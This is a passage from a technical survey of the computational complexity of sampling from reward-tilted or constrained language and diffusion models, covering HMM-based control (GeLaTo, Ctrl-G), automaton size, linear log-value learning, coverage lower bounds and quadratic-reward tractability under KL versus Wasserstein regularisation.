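| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.095 | 0.525 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.138 | 0.5475 | 1 |

For a response of four tokens, Z is 0.138, and a response drawn from the tilted distribution starts with "gets" with probability 0.1 × 0.525/0.138, or 38%. The phrase first appears at the end in 31% of responses from the tilted distribution, compared with 86% under masking, because masking changes nothing until the constraint is about to become impossible to satisfy and then forces the phrase. Zhang and colleagues show the same effect in real text. When they required a sentence to end with "in the park", a masking tool attached the phrase to unrelated words.

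The recursion also handles soft tilts that are products of one factor per token, where each factor depends on the token and the automaton's state. We multiply each term of the sum by its factor. The example with one hundred weighted bits is a special case where the automaton has a single state. The table for knapsack with small numbers is also a special case, where the state is the running total.

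### How large the automaton gets

Any constraint on responses of bounded length can be represented by a finite automaton, but the automaton may need a huge number of states. To check one clause of a CNF formula, an automaton only has to track its position and whether the clause is already true. To check 100 clauses, it may have to track which of them are already true, which allows up to 2^100 combinations at each position. The recursion is therefore consistent with the NP-hardness of satisfiability. The number of states grows in the same way when a response must contain many keywords in any order, but it stays manageable for three or five keywords.

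*Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that finite automata recognise only regular languages, which excludes most data formats and programming languages. To recognise nested JSON, for example, an automaton has to track which brackets are open. With two kinds of bracket, this takes about 2,000 states for a nesting depth of 10 and about two billion for a depth of 30.

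### A hidden Markov model in place of the language model

A neural language model doesn't have finite memory, so the recursion can't compute its values, even for a simple automaton. In *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023) propose GeLaTo, which approximates the language model with an HMM. They sample unconstrained text from the language model and fit the HMM to it by maximum likelihood, which minimises the KL divergence of the language model from the HMM. During generation, the language model supplies the next-token probabilities and the HMM supplies V̂. GeLaTo handles only keywords, but its successor Ctrl-G, from the 2024 paper, handles any finite automaton.

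The same HMM works for every constraint, whereas a trained value network usually needs new training data for each family of constraints. The constraint also always holds, because V̂ is zero for any token that makes success impossible. On CommonGen, a benchmark that asks for a sentence containing three to five given concepts, both methods satisfied the constraint every time with GPT2-large. Two earlier methods with trained classifiers, FUDGE and NADO, satisfied it 47% and 89% of the time.

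The sampler doesn't follow π*, however, because the HMM's values differ from the language model's. Zhang and colleagues justify using the HMM's values by assuming that, given the text so far, the fluency of the rest is independent of whether it satisfies the constraint. They acknowledge that this assumption fails if developers have already fine-tuned the language model to follow the constraint. In that case, they use a weighted geometric mean of the two models' next-token probabilities and no longer try to sample from π*.

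A small KL divergence between the language model and the HMM doesn't guarantee that the HMM's values for rare constraints are accurate. Suppose the language model satisfies a constraint once in a thousand attempts. Even if its divergence from the HMM is only 0.01 nats over complete responses, the HMM could underestimate this probability by a factor of about 60,000. An error factor shared by all candidate tokens would cancel in the next-token rule, but the factor may differ between tokens.

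Evaluations of Ctrl-G have measured the compliance and quality of its outputs, not their distance from π*. In a human evaluation of text editing, a 7-billion-parameter model with Ctrl-G beat GPT-4 by over 30% in how often it produced fluent text that satisfied the constraints. Because the HMM's values are exact for complete responses, a developer could also use them in SMC with a rejection step. This corrects the bias using about H² queries, provided that the values are always within a constant factor of V*.

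### When the constraint is a neural network

Automata can't easily express properties such as politeness. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) keeps the HMM and uses it to estimate the probability that the finished text will have an attribute such as a given style or persona. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* instead approximates both the language model and the constraint afresh at each step. The constraint here is a neural network that gives a complete text a probability of having the attribute. For each candidate token, the method works as follows:

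1. Draw one possible continuation, with the help of a smaller model that fills in missing words.
2. Treat the tokens of the continuation as independent, each with its conditional distribution given the rest of the sampled text.
3. Replace the neural network by its first-order expansion around the sampled text. The expansion is linear in the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens), so its mean depends only on the mean embedding.

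The mean of this expansion serves as V̂. Each step loses information. If the sampled continuation mentions New York, "New" and "York" each make the other nearly certain, so the second step gives almost no weight to Los Angeles, even if it is equally likely under the language model. The linear expansion can be very inaccurate for a text that differs from the sample in several words. The method also considers only the most likely next tokens, so the others can never appear, and KL(π* || π̂) is infinite if π* gives any of them positive probability.

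The paper reports that the generated texts satisfied constraints on toxicity, sentiment and topic with probability above 95%, with no loss of quality as measured by perplexity (how improbable a text is under a language model). This is useful control over the output, but it doesn't guarantee that the texts follow the target distribution.

### Learning log-values that are linear in known features

With an HMM and an automaton, V* is a linear function of known quantities, with the table entries F_t(z, q) as coefficients. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi make a similar assumption about the logarithm of V*. They suppose that for every prefix s and next token a at position t,

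β · log V*(sa) = ⟨θ_t, φ_t(sa)⟩ + c(s).

Here φ_t(sa) is a known vector of d features and θ_t is an unknown vector of d coefficients. The term c(s) doesn't depend on a, so it cancels in the next-token rule. Learning π* then means learning d numbers per position. This assumption matches a neural network in which fine-tuning changes only the last layer. The example of the hundred weighted bits satisfies it with one feature, the value of the latest bit.

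Their algorithm, MTSS, fits θ_t from the last position to the first. At each position it builds a small set of prefixes whose features together cover the directions that matter, and estimates θ_t from those. Working backwards helps because the algorithm can use the parameters it has already fitted for later positions to generate good continuations. By the identity for the objective J, applied after a prefix, β · log V* is the mean reward of continuations drawn from π* minus β times their KL divergence from the base model. The algorithm can therefore estimate β · log V* without waiting for the base model to produce good continuations by chance.

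If the assumption holds, the algorithm comes within ε of the maximum of J. It draws a number of next-token samples that is polynomial in d, H, 1/ε, a bound on the coefficients and the token-level coverage. This number doesn't depend on the vocabulary size, so a "token" can be a longer unit, such as one lemma of a proof. Foster and his co-authors describe the result as a proof of concept because the polynomial's exponents are large.

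Small token-level coverage is not enough without the linearity assumption. In the example with k secret bits, the coverage is at most 2, but every algorithm needs about 2^k reward queries. The assumption fails in this example unless the features contain information about the secret.

A reward that is linear in the features doesn't guarantee linear log-values. Suppose a base model writes m fair bits and then a final bit, which is 1 if the first m bits satisfy a formula and 0 otherwise. The reward is the final bit, so it is linear, but the value of a prefix depends on how many of its completions satisfy the formula. At 1/β = m ln 2, sampling from π* is NP-hard, by the same argument as when the formula is in the reward.

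### Why coverage still matters

When only the reward of a complete response is linear in the features, *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* proves a lower bound in terms of sequence-level coverage. The algorithm doesn't know the reward's coefficients θ. It may name any coefficients and receive a sample from the corresponding tilted model, but it sees the features of a response only after drawing it. If rewards differ by at most 1 and the coverage can be as large as C, the algorithm needs at least on the order of

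min{exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C}

samples, unless it queries the reward of at least an eighth of all possible responses.

The proof uses one hidden good response that the base model rarely produces. The algorithm can guess coefficients until the corresponding model makes this response likely, which takes a number of guesses exponential in d. Otherwise it must draw about C responses from the base model. With β = 0.05 and 8,000 features, the first two terms of the bound are both about 22,000. Sequence-level coverage can reach exp(1/β) for these rewards, or about 5 × 10^8, and the middle term is the square root of that value. The paper's introduction omits the factor of one half in the exponent, which overstates the bound.

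The difficulty here is finding the right tilt, because the algorithm gets samples from any tilt it specifies. The bound therefore doesn't apply to someone who already knows the reward's coefficients.

The paper's SpannerSampling algorithm needs few reward queries, even when the coverage is large. It draws many responses from the base model but queries the reward only when a response's features point in a direction it hasn't yet explored. The number of reward queries is polynomial in d and doesn't depend on the coverage, while the number of samples is proportional to the coverage, up to polynomial factors. This suits tasks where rewards come from human raters or slow proof checkers and running the model is comparatively easy.

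### Linear and quadratic rewards for diffusion models

Researchers have worked out in more detail which tilts are easy to sample from and which are hard for diffusion models, whose outputs are vectors x in d-dimensional space. *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) assumes that the algorithm can query the exact scores of the base distribution at every noise level. The paper absorbs the temperature into the reward and measures error by Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the root-mean-square distance that samples from one distribution must move to become samples from the other.

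Linear rewards, r(x) = ⟨v, x⟩, are always tractable. The noise follows a bell curve, and multiplying a bell curve by the exponential of a linear function only shifts it. If s_σ(x) is the base distribution's score at noise level σ, the tilted distribution's score is

v/√(1 − σ²) + s_σ(x + σ²v/√(1 − σ²)).

An algorithm can therefore run an ordinary diffusion sampler on the tilted distribution by querying the original scores at shifted points.

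A quadratic reward has the form r(x) = xᵀAx for a symmetric matrix A. The difficulty of sampling depends on the sign of A and on its rank, the number of independent directions that affect the reward.

Positive quadratics of low rank are tractable. We can write such a reward as ½‖Lx‖², where L has one row for each direction, and use the identity

exp(½‖Lx‖²) = mean of exp(⟨Lx, z⟩) over a standard Gaussian vector z.

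The tilted distribution is therefore a mixture of linear tilts, one for each z. The algorithm estimates the normalising constants of these tilts on a grid of z values, picks a z with the right probability, and samples from its linear tilt. The grid's dimension equals the rank, so the running time is exponential in the rank but polynomial in d. At full rank the problem is NP-hard, by a reduction from maximum cut.

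Sampling is hard for negative quadratic rewards, even at rank one. The proof uses the partition problem, which is to decide whether whole numbers w₁, …, w_d can be split into two groups with equal sums. The base distribution is uniform over vectors x of +1s and −1s, where the sign of xᵢ determines which group wᵢ is in. The reward is −(d + 5)(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d)², which is 0 for an equal split and at most −(d + 5) for any other. If an equal split exists, a sample from the tilted distribution is an equal split with probability at least 200/201. The mixture method doesn't help because the logarithm of a positive mixture of linear exponentials is convex, while a negative quadratic is concave.

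The hard instances need exponentially large numbers. Moitra and colleagues note that their theorem does not rule out an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of A's entries, although they think one is unlikely to exist.

*The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) extends the mixture method to any convex reward that depends on only k directions and doesn't change too steeply. The extended method takes the reward's tangent planes at a grid of points and adds up their exponentials. After rescaling, this gives a mixture of linear tilts that lies above the target tilt, and rejection sampling corrects the difference. If L is the reward's largest slope and R is the radius of the region that the k coordinates can reach, the method needs at most (1 + 4LR)^k planes. For LR = 5 and k = 2, this bound is 441 planes, and the acceptance rate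 is at least about 1 in 1,200. For k = 10 and the same LR, the bound is about 10^13 planes.

### Changing the regulariser

Exponential tilting is the optimal solution only because the objective J measures closeness to the base model by KL divergence. Moitra and colleagues also consider the squared Wasserstein distance. The optimal sampler then draws x from the base model and moves it to the point y that maximises

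r(y) − λ‖y − x‖²,

where λ sets the cost of moving. For a concave reward, this is a convex optimisation problem, which standard methods solve efficiently. That includes the negative quadratics that are hard under KL.

| Reward | KL divergence | Squared Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tractable | Tractable |
| Positive quadratic, low rank | Tractable | Tractable |
| Positive quadratic, any rank | NP-hard | NP-hard |
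| Negative quadratic, even rank one | NP-hard | Tractable |

The proof of the hard Wasserstein case uses a version of the problem that fixes the maximum distance instead of charging for it.

Changing the regulariser changes the target distribution, so it doesn't make the original problem easier. In one of their examples, the base distribution has two equal peaks at −2 and 2, and the reward is highest at 2. Tilting keeps both peaks close to where they were and gives more weight to the one at 2. The Wasserstein solution moves the peak at −2 to 0, where the base distribution's density is about 3% of its maximum. Someone who uses the base model to keep outputs realistic may not want this.

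### What applies to text

The hardness proofs for quadratic rewards apply directly to language models because the proofs' base distribution, a string of fair coin flips, is the simplest autoregressive model, with tokens standing for +1 and −1. But if the numbers in the partition problem are small, the rank-one case is tractable because an automaton can track the running total.

The result for linear rewards doesn't extend to every base model whose next-token probabilities are easy to compute. The model whose final bit checks a formula has this property, but sampling from its linear tilt is NP-hard. If its scores at every noise level were also easy to compute, the diffusion sampler would find satisfying assignments efficiently. Exact scores can therefore be much more informative than next-token probabilities, and assuming access to them can hide the hard part of the problem.

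The mixture method works for tokens whenever the individual tilts are tractable. For example, the clause-picking sampler for DNF formulas uses one simple tilt per clause. If the base model is an HMM, the backward recursion could compute the normalising constants for tilts that are products of one factor per token.

Wasserstein regularisation depends more heavily on continuous space. One could measure the distance between two texts by the number of tokens that differ, but the resulting optimisation problem is not convex. If the reward is 1 for strings that satisfy a formula and 0 for all others, and the penalty for changing a token is less than 1/H, then the best move from any string leads to a satisfying string, so finding that move solves SAT.

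Both papers on diffusion models assume exact scores, but in practice a model learns its scores from samples of the base distribution. The learned scores may have a small average error on those samples, but the linear-tilt algorithm evaluates them at shifted points, where the network may have had little training data. Moitra and colleagues leave open how such errors affect the result. A value function trained on a language model's rollouts can be inaccurate for the same reason, because π* can put high probability on prefixes that the base model rarely generates.
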